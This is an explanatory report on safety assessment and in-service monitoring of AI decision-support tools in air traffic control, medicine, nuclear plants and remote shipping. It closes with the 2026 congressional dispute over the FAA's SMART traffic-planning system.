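|---|---|---|
| Cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
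| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant, but the 12% reduction in cancers found between screenings was not, because the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and narrowly did. The trial therefore shows that replacing most second readings did not make these cancers much more common, but it does not show whether doing so made them less common.

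Lund University reports 82 cancers between screenings with AI and 93 without. Combined with the sensitivities, those numbers imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. Screening with AI therefore found about 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Chance may explain part of this gap. The extra cancers found with AI probably also included slow-growing ones that would have appeared later or, in some cases, never caused harm. Finding a cancer early can still save a life, but a two-year follow-up can't show how often it did.

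Even so, this trial provides stronger evidence than any of the air traffic assessments, because it compares two complete screening operations in real service. The researchers also checked safety during the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. A trial like this is possible because screening finds several cancers in every 1,000 women. Fatal collisions are too rare for any air traffic trial to be large enough to compare their rates.

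The result applies to the trial's arrangement and software version. A later version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the version in the Swedish trial. This is probably an improvement, but it also changes which women get two readers. If the software failed, a clinic that had cut its staff to match the lower workload would have to return to two readers and do about 1.8 times as many readings. Unlike aircraft in flight, the images can usually wait a few days while the clinic finds more radiologists.

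Clinics that want to keep both radiologists can use AI as an extra reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study by Dembrower and colleagues in which two radiologists read every examination without seeing the AI's result. A high enough AI score sent the examination to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This is much closer to a purely additional tool, because a low score removes none of the human checks. But it saves no first or second readings, and each false alarm adds work to the discussion.

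### Nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators grade AI by what could happen if it is wrong and by how much it influences or replaces the operator. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) 2023 strategic plan for AI combines the two in four levels. At Level 1, AI offers guidance or automates office work that doesn't affect plant safety, security or control. At Level 2, it makes recommendations that could affect safety, security or control, and a person vets and carries out each one. At Level 3, it acts under human supervision, and at Level 4, it operates without relying on a person. A nuclear version of the conflict adviser would be Level 2 even if its software were simple.

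In 2024 the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint principles that likewise consider an AI system's autonomy together with the consequences of its failure. The principles are guidance, and the existing rules on plant safety still apply. For example, a US plant may make many changes without the NRC's prior approval, but it needs approval for any change that would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident already covered in its safety analysis.

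Nuclear operators have started with document search. In late 2024, for example, the owner of the Diablo Canyon plant in California announced the installation of Neutron Enterprise, a generative AI tool from Atomic Canyon that helps staff search the plant's technical documents. The tool's influence on the reactor is indirect, but an engineer could still miss a relevant limit or work from an outdated procedure. Staff can protect against this by opening the current controlled document before they act. If control-room staff asked the same tool for instructions during an emergency, its influence and the consequences of an error would both increase, and the original assessment would no longer apply.

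For major changes to a control room, the NRC's review guidance calls for simulator trials in which whole crews handle realistic events. Nuclear operators tend to have more time than controllers. British regulators normally expect automatic systems to keep a new plant safe for about the first 30 minutes of a fault without human action. This gives a crew time to check a tool's advice against instruments and procedures, though the check is unreliable if the tool uses the same faulty data.

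### Remotely operated ships

Some highly automated ships rely on people ashore to monitor them, adjust their plans or take direct control. Direct control goes beyond decision support, but operators use displays and alarms to decide when and how to take it. In *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers*, Neurohr, Saager and colleagues (2025) sort the sources of hazard into the data link, the display and controls, and the human operator. They add a category for equipment that works as designed but is inadequate for the task, such as a display that doesn't warn the operator when its data are old.

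Their example is a ship that enters a difficult harbour under automatic control and needs help from the operator ashore. Suppose the ship moves at six knots, the operator's picture is ten seconds old, and the operator needs 20 seconds to understand the situation and take over. The ship travels about 31 metres during the data delay and another 62 metres before the operator acts. An engineer studying the link might accept the ten-second delay, and a human factors specialist working with a live picture might accept the 20 seconds. But the ship travels 93 metres during the two delays combined, and the harbour may not have that much room.

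The usual methods of analysis tend to treat these problems separately. Neurohr and colleagues reviewed 15 such methods. Six covered the operator's errors but not faults in the link or the display. Two covered the equipment but not the operator as a source of hazards, although one of them, the European Maritime Safety Agency's risk tool, includes whether operators can respond in time to limit a failure. Only four methods covered every category, some only after other researchers had extended them.

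The team recommends either a broad method such as STPA, with suitable extensions, or a technical method combined with one for human factors. It gives the example of combining the European risk tool with the Functional Resonance Analysis Method. The case for covering both technical and human factors is convincing, but the review is a preliminary expert judgement of which categories each method can address, and it doesn't measure how well they do so. Nobody has yet used the review to assess an actual centre, so it can't show which combination finds the most hazards.

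### The fields compared

| Field | Time to check the advice | Likely harm from a mistake | Main way of judging the tool | Important gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control | Seconds to minutes | Collision, possibly hundreds of deaths | Severity and likelihood of each hazard | Few trials with deliberately wrong advice |
| Sepsis treatment | Minutes to hours | Injury or death of one patient | Hazard analysis, past records and simulation | Effect on real patients |
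| Breast screening | Usually days | A missed cancer or needless tests | Randomised comparison of whole operations | Long-term benefit, newer software versions |
| Nuclear plants | Often 30 minutes or more | Rare, but possibly widespread and lasting | Consequence of failure and influence on operators | Little experience with AI that advises control rooms |
| Remotely operated ships | Seconds in harbour, longer at sea | Collision, grounding or pollution | Technical and human-factors analysis together | No test of the combined methods on a working centre |

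## Documenting the case, accepting the risk and watching the tool in service

The conflict adviser's team now has to put its hazard table, risk estimates, trial results and list of requirements into documents that a manager can sign and that other people can check against events a year later. The FAA provides forms for this in Annex A of its July 2026 manual.

### Describing the system and filling in the worksheet

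The team writes the system description first, because every later entry depends on it. The FAA asks for the current equipment and procedures, the proposed change, the assumptions, and any planned changes that might affect the result. The adviser's description should give the model's version number, the 20 sectors, the traffic limit, and a new route structure that the centre plans to open in the spring. The assessment covers only that version under those conditions.

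The panel then completes a hazard analysis worksheet for each hazard. The table below groups the worksheet's 16 numbered fields. Its entries are invented and cover only the Hazardous effect of unsafe advice. The Catastrophic effect needs its own entries for severity, likelihood and risk.

| Fields | Entry for the conflict adviser |
|---|---|
| 1–2: Identifier and hazard | CA-03: the adviser displays unsafe but plausible advice |
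| 3–4: Cause and system state | The model misjudges a climb or receives wrong traffic data; heavy traffic |
| 5–6: Controls and their justification | The older alarm warns of most new conflicts, sometimes with less than a minute left; on-board equipment advises the crews if the reported altitudes are right |
| 7–9: Effect, severity and reasons | Two aircraft pass within 100 feet; Hazardous, because the controller may have moved on to another problem |
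| 10–12: Likelihood, reasons and initial risk | About 2 in 10 million sector-hours if controllers accept all unsafe advice; Remote, so the risk is high |
| 13–14: Requirements, whether planned, and who is responsible | Rule-based check on every suggestion (yes, engineering manager); pilots confirm their altitude (yes, operations manager) |
| 15: Predicted residual risk and reasons | About 2 in 100 million sector-hours once the requirements are in place; medium |
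| 16: Safety performance target | No more than 10 unsafe suggestions displayed in any 30 days |

The initial risk assumes that controllers accept all unsafe advice, because nobody had tested them when the panel first met. The predicted residual risk assumes that they accept 24% of it, the top of the range from the trial with 20 controllers. It also assumes that the model meets its limit of 1 unsafe suggestion in 5,000 and that shared faults account for only 1% of the cases controllers accept. If near misses are later more common than predicted, an investigator can use the written reasons to find out which assumption was wrong.

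The FAA encourages panel members to agree unanimously on the entries but defines consensus as the judgement of a majority. Outvoted members should write down their reasons and data, and the document must include this dissent for the person who will accept the risk. Technical experts who advise the panel have no vote, but they can add an opposing opinion in an appendix. A panel assessing a decision-support tool should expect some dissent, since a controller and a software engineer may disagree about how often a busy person will catch a bad suggestion.

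### Giving each requirement an owner and evidence

Each requirement the organisation plans to implement needs the signature of a manager who can fund it and make sure it happens. If the adviser's supplier is responsible for the rule-based check, the FAA also needs the supplier's signature on file. Everything marked as planned in the signed worksheet must be in place by the time the tool enters service, even if the risk is only medium or low.

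The owner then has to record objective evidence, which means proof from observation, measurement, testing or something similar. For the adviser's training course, attendance records show that controllers took it, and a retest with different errors gives some evidence that it worked.

Managers who decide to drop a requirement must contact the panel and check whether the predicted risk and the monitoring plan still hold. The revised document must explain the decision and include any dissent. The panel can also record weaker "safety recommendations", such as advising controllers to "remain vigilant", but these need no owner and cannot lower the predicted risk.

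### Planning the monitoring before launch

The FAA's monitoring form has 11 fields. Several repeat fields from the worksheet, and the others record the person responsible, the tasks, the start date, how often that person reports and for how long. A hazard caused by unfamiliarity with a new procedure may need only a short period of monitoring, while new rules for separating aircraft may need several years.

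The performance target should be based on events common enough to count, rather than on the worst credible effect. The team therefore chose unsafe suggestions on the display. At the predicted rate, unsafe advice would cause a near collision at the adviser's centre less than once in 250 years, so the centre would probably meet a target of "no near collisions" for a decade or more even if the tool were ten times as dangerous as predicted. If nobody collects the data that a target needs, collecting them becomes a safety requirement too.

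### Who signs

The signatures follow a fixed order. An expert in the FAA's method may sign first to confirm that the reasoning follows the process, although only some offices require this. The approver signs next, followed by the person who accepts the risk. Some changes also need the signature of the FAA's director of safety policy and performance (the "safety policy director" below).

| Result of the analysis | Signatures |
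|---|---|
| No hazards, local change | A manager above facility level approves the document |
| No hazards, national change | The headquarters directors of the affected branches and the safety policy director approve it |
| Medium or low risk from the start | An approver, and a risk acceptor from the organisation that will use the tool; their rank depends on the change's scope and who it affects |
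| Initially high risk, reduced to medium or low | An approver and a risk acceptor, plus a regional operations director and the safety policy director; the FAA's separate oversight service must approve the measures that reduce the risk |
| Risk still high | Managers may approve the document, but nobody may accept the risk and the change cannot go ahead |

The first estimate of the adviser's risk was high, so the adviser needs approval from the oversight service, which is independent of the branch that runs air traffic control. The FAA treats a change at a single centre as national rather than local if it has high visibility or a potential political impact. A learned model that suggests how to separate aircraft probably meets that test.

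Approving the analysis and accepting the risk are separate decisions. The approver, who cannot have been a member of the panel, confirms that the panel followed the method, that its assumptions are reasonable and that its findings are complete and accurate. The risk acceptor comes from the organisation that will use the tool and confirms in writing that they understand and accept the remaining risk. They also become accountable for implementing the requirements and carrying out the monitoring.

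The difference matters because, as the last row of the table shows, an excellent analysis can conclude that a tool is too dangerous to use. Managers should then approve the analysis and stop the project. If a single signature covered both decisions, a manager who wanted the tool might feel pressure to have the conclusion changed. Even after accepting the risk, the organisation still has to weigh costs and benefits before it goes ahead.

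### Turning the documents into a safety case

The worksheets show each hazard separately, but a manager also has to judge whether the whole operation will be safe enough. A safety case explains how the evidence supports that judgement. Regulation (EU) 2017/373 similarly requires air traffic providers in Europe to have a complete, documented and valid argument that a change will meet its safety criteria and continue to meet them.

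The main claim about the adviser could be that, at today's traffic limit and outside storms, controllers using version 1.0 give fewer unsafe instructions than they did unaided, and that no remaining risk is high. The team would switch the suggestions off in storms until it has tested enough storm cases. The outline below supports the claim with invented results.

| Supporting claim | Argument | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
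|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 in 5,000 displayed suggestions is unsafe | The test cases match current traffic, and the developers never used them for tuning | 15,000 independent cases without a failure | New routes open in the spring |
| Controllers act on at most 24% of unsafe suggestions | The trial used heavy traffic and errors that had passed the rule-based check | They acted on 6 of 60, with 24% as the upper limit | Errors were far more common than in service, so controllers may have been more alert |
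| A single wrong altitude report cannot mislead every check | The tool ignores an aircraft until its pilot confirms the altitude | Tests with false altitudes | A report can go wrong after the pilot has confirmed it |
| Controllers can cope if the tool visibly stops | Traffic stays within the limit for unaided work | Simulated outages in heavy traffic | Skills may fade after months of use |

A reviewer can combine the first two rows with the earlier assumption that controllers go wrong after one in 10,000 good suggestions:

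*1/5,000 × 24% + 1/10,000 ≈ 0.00015 unsafe instructions per conflict*

Unaided controllers issue unsafe instructions at a rate of 0.0002, so the tool appears to prevent about a quarter of them. But this estimate assumes that controllers go wrong after one in 10,000 good suggestions, and nobody has measured that rate. If it is one in 6,500, the benefit disappears. No simulator trial could tell these rates apart, because it would need tens of thousands of suggestions. Monitoring the tool in service could, because the centre produces 365,000 suggestions a year. The third row has a more urgent weakness. If an altitude report that fails after confirmation could still cause a fatal collision through a common fault, the risk is high under the FAA's rules and the main claim is false. The team would then have to repeat the confirmation or find a second source of altitude data before launch.

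### The Nimrod Review and one-sided arguments

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had compiled a safety case for the fleet between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss.

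Haddon-Cave found that the people involved in the Nimrod safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and they treated the safety case largely as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems handed over its part with many hazards still open or unclassified, and the independent adviser, QinetiQ, endorsed the work without checking it properly.

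Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, has objected more generally that people whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. She would have engineers look for ways it could be unsafe. The adviser's team is open to this bias because it has spent years on the tool and hopes its main claim is true.

Defenders of safety cases reply that critics can at least see where to attack an explicit argument. People can also fill in a worksheet thoughtlessly, and its readers may never learn that the whole assessment depends on an unmeasured rate. The Haddon-Cave review proposed keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases" and making them shorter, easier to understand and closer to the people who operate the equipment.

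The usual remedy is to have independent reviewers challenge the case and to record the evidence against each claim. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend recording "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false, together with the answer to each. The last column of the adviser's outline is a simple version of this. If the Nimrod's safety case had listed each unresolved hazard beside the claim it undermined, presenting the case as finished would have been hard.

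Independent challengers need time, access to the model and the freedom to choose their own test cases. Appointing them is not enough, since the Nimrod project had an independent adviser and its safety case still failed. The centre using the AI tool could give two outside controllers and an engineer three weeks to find traffic situations in which the tool gives dangerous advice, and have them report directly to the person who accepts the risk. Similarly, the FAA's safety staff assess some new systems in working conditions, independently of the office introducing them. There is little direct evidence on how many accidents such measures prevent, but they address the failures that Haddon-Cave described.

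### What to watch once the tool is in use

At the limit of 1 in 5,000, the adviser displays about six unsafe suggestions a month. To find them, engineers can replay each day's traffic through separate software and have a controller review the cases it flags. If the controller on duty rejected a suggestion, the software has to simulate what would have happened if the aircraft had followed it.

The target of 10 in 30 days allows for chance. If the true rate is exactly at the limit, the count will exceed 10 in about 4% of months. If the rate doubles, the count has a 65% chance of exceeding 10 in the first month and an 88% chance of doing so at least once in two months. A lower threshold would detect the problem sooner but raise more false alarms, and managers who see too many may stop taking them seriously.

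**Accepted wrong advice** is the most valuable measure because it tests the assumption that was hardest to test before launch. The centre would see about 73 unsafe suggestions in a year. If controllers act on seven of them, the acceptance rate is about 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 19%. This estimate is somewhat more precise than the one from the simulator trial, and the errors occur at their natural frequency and reach many different controllers, but the centre has to wait a year for the result.

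Overrides are easy to count but hard to interpret. Suppose controllers reject 12% of suggestions in the first month and 5% in the sixth. The advice may have improved, or controllers may have stopped checking it. The team can look at controllers' response times. If controllers used to speak 12 seconds after a suggestion appeared and now speak after four, they may be checking less, though practice could also make them faster. Simulator tests after six and twelve months would help settle the question. Asking controllers to type a reason for every rejection would make rejecting advice more work than accepting it, so interviewing a sample of them after their shifts is better.

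Outage records should show how long the tool was unavailable, how heavy the traffic was and when the controller noticed. They should also include deliberate shutdowns, because frequent shutdowns in a sector may point to a problem with nuisance advice. Controllers can also report problems through the FAA's confidential Air Traffic Safety Action Program, which is useful for confusing situations that automatic counts would miss.

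**Drift** means that conditions gradually move away from those in which the developers trained and tested the model. Some drift is visible in the inputs. When the new routes open, for example, the share of cases outside the operating domain might rise from 1% to 4%. The team should then test the model on recent traffic without waiting for more unsafe suggestions.

Other drift does not show in the inputs. If airlines adopt a fuel-saving procedure and aircraft begin to climb more slowly, the same flight plan and starting position will lead to a different path. The team can detect this by comparing each predicted path with the one the aircraft flew, leaving out aircraft that the controller turned. It should report results separately for each sector and type of weather, because a serious change in one of 20 sectors can leave the average almost unchanged.

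**Use beyond the original purpose** often begins with decisions made outside the control room. A manager might raise the traffic limit, staff the sector with one controller at night, or use the override records to judge controllers' performance. Using the records this way changes nothing on the display, but controllers who expect criticism for rejecting suggestions will probably accept more of them, including unsafe ones. The person responsible for monitoring therefore needs to see staffing plans and management policies as well as software logs.

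### When the results are worse than predicted

If monitoring shows more risk than the panel predicted, the requirements may not be working, the first estimate may have been wrong, or the tool may have created a hazard that nobody foresaw. The risk acceptor can accept the new level of risk or reconvene the panel to look for further requirements. Either way, the document needs a revision and new signatures.

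This choice lets a manager raise the accepted risk when a tool performs worse than expected, but the new level cannot be high, and the manager has to sign for it by name. If the adviser misses its target three months in a row, the centre should probably switch off the suggestions while the panel meets. It would be sensible to agree on that rule before launch, while nobody depends on the tool.

Once monitoring confirms the predicted risk, the adviser and its requirements become part of the operational system against which the FAA measures later changes. The FAA requires the established monitoring to continue, which is especially important for a learned tool because its error rate depends on the traffic.

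### Which changes reopen the assessment

The FAA distinguishes between minor revisions of the document, numbered 1.1 or 1.2, and major ones, numbered 2.0, which are the only ones that need new signatures. In general, a change is major if it may affect the assumptions, hazards, causes or estimated risk. The table applies this rule to the adviser.

| Change | What the team should do |
|---|---|
| An updated chart that affects no hazard | Make a minor revision |
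| More test results that support the same risk rating | Make a minor revision |
| The same type of model, retrained on newer traffic | Repeat the tests, compare the two versions' errors and obtain new signatures |
| Removal of the altitude confirmation | Reconvene the panel and obtain new signatures |
| Suggestions for speed as well as heading and level | Analyse the hazards of the new function |
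| A higher traffic limit or fewer controllers | Analyse the change as a new use, even if the software stays the same |

Retraining is the case most likely to cause disagreement. Developers may call it maintenance because the model does the same job and scores better on average, but the new version can make different mistakes from the ones controllers have practised recognising. In the worst case, the model improves in ordinary traffic and gets worse near a military area, where its mistakes are harder to notice. If its errors have clearly changed, the team should repeat at least part of the controller trial.

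Under US medical device rules, a manufacturer can reduce this work by agreeing a plan with the FDA in advance. The plan describes certain updates, the tests each one must pass and the limits it must stay within. The adviser's team could propose a similar plan for routine retraining. A plan covering updates to a general-purpose language model would be hard to justify, because the supplier may not disclose what it has changed.

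### The dispute over SMART

Much of the dispute over SMART, the FAA's traffic-planning system, concerns whether the agency completed documents of this kind. SMART's inputs include airline schedules, weather and airport capacity, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*. SMART is one of two systems in an $875 million software contract. The FAA began using SMART on 21 September 2026 for the three main airports around Washington.

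Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, argued that better tools would lead to much better decisions and called the change "transformational" (The Jerusalem Post, *FAA asked to pause use of Washington-area flight management AI tool*). Representative Don Beyer of Virginia had doubts about the launch. In early October he said that a conversation with Bedford had eased some of them (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*).

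Beyer nevertheless helped lead a letter dated 9 October asking the FAA to pause the system. In the letter, published by Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026), the lawmakers asked whether the FAA had completed and signed a safety risk management document, and requested a copy. They also asked who decided to put SMART into service, whether the FAA skipped any review steps to meet the launch date, and how it tested the models with degraded data and in severe weather. Finally, they asked whether the agency had classed SMART as high-impact AI under the White House rules, and whether it recorded when staff overrode a recommendation.

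The lawmakers wrote that several sources had told them frontline safety staff received only a few days' notice of the launch, or none. They understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any national deployment, and asked which measures would be used to judge whether it had succeeded. They requested answers by 19 October. House Democrats also asked for an audit of the system that month.

The FAA expanded SMART to all 22 en-route centres on 10 November, after 50 of the planned 90 days. The savings it reported total about 30 hours and 14,000 gallons of fuel across 180 rerouted flights, or fewer than four flights a day. Even if none of the 180 caused a safety problem, that would support only the claim that fewer than about 1 in 60 reroutes does. Staff may have reviewed many more recommendations, but the reported benefits do not include them.

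The controllers' union said the FAA had not consulted it on SMART's design, testing or implementation, according to BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026). The FAA says its specialists validate the recommendations and controllers keep the final say. Under its own manual, the agency must notify the affected unions before a safety panel meets, and the panel's report lists everyone who attended. If a panel assessed SMART, that list would show whether a union representative took part.

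### The ground stop and the November letter

On 13 November, three days after the expansion, a technical problem led the FAA to stop departures across the country for several hours. Sources told CBS News that an update to the network connecting the air traffic control system had caused the outage (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*). The FAA ruled out SMART as a contributor and said it does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*).

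That separation is a good reason to doubt that SMART caused the outage, and it also limits how the tool could do harm. SMART could still create a hazard, because people act on its recommendations and so change the traffic. For example, SMART might underestimate the traffic in a sector and recommend sending more flights there. If specialists and local managers accepted the recommendation, a controller could have more aircraft than they can safely handle, even though no data passed from SMART to the controller's display. A safety assessment would have to show how likely the specialists are to notice such a mistake.

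On 24 November, 24 House Democrats wrote to the FAA again, saying they had yet to receive "any substantive information proving the system was properly validated" before the expansion. They asked which data the FAA had used to validate SMART and how it would keep traffic control running if the software failed. They also raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace of the deployment. If those reports are accurate, the retaliation would weaken any assessment, because staff need to feel safe enough to put their dissent in writing.

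The lawmakers asked the FAA to reply by 30 November. No reply appears to have been made public by early December, although the FAA may have answered privately.

| Question | Publicly known | Apparently not public by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Did the FAA assess SMART's safety? | Lawmakers have asked for the signed document | Whether the document exists, what it concludes and who signed it |
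| What did the evaluation find? | The FAA expanded the system after 50 of the planned 90 days | The measures of success and any safety results |
| How do people check the advice? | Specialists validate it and controllers have the final say | How often specialists reject it, and how they were trained |
| What happens if SMART fails? | The FAA says it played no part in the ground stop | The plans for an outage or misleading output |
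| Who took part? | The union says the FAA did not consult it | The FAA's full account of its consultations |

The FAA keeps completed safety documents in its own tracking system, so a thorough, signed assessment could exist even though none is public. The agency's statements about fuel savings and human control do not show that one exists.

SMART influences traffic flows across the country, so it almost certainly counts as a change to the national airspace system, and FAA rules require some safety record for every such change. The record could be a short Safety Decision, a panel's finding of no hazards, or a full document with worksheets and a monitoring plan. A Safety Decision would be surprising, because it would mean the FAA saw no potential hazard in a tool that recommends where to send traffic. A full document would name the person who accepted the risk and list the targets SMART has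 to meet.

The expansion may also change how the White House rules apply. The Washington trial might have qualified under the rules' exemption for limited pilot programmes, but a system covering all 22 centres is hard to describe as limited in scale.

The FAA could answer the main question without releasing technical details by stating which type of document it completed, when, and who signed it. The original 90-day period ends on 20 December 2026. Results from that period would be more useful than figures on fuel savings if they included how often SMART's recommendations were wrong and how often specialists caught the errors.
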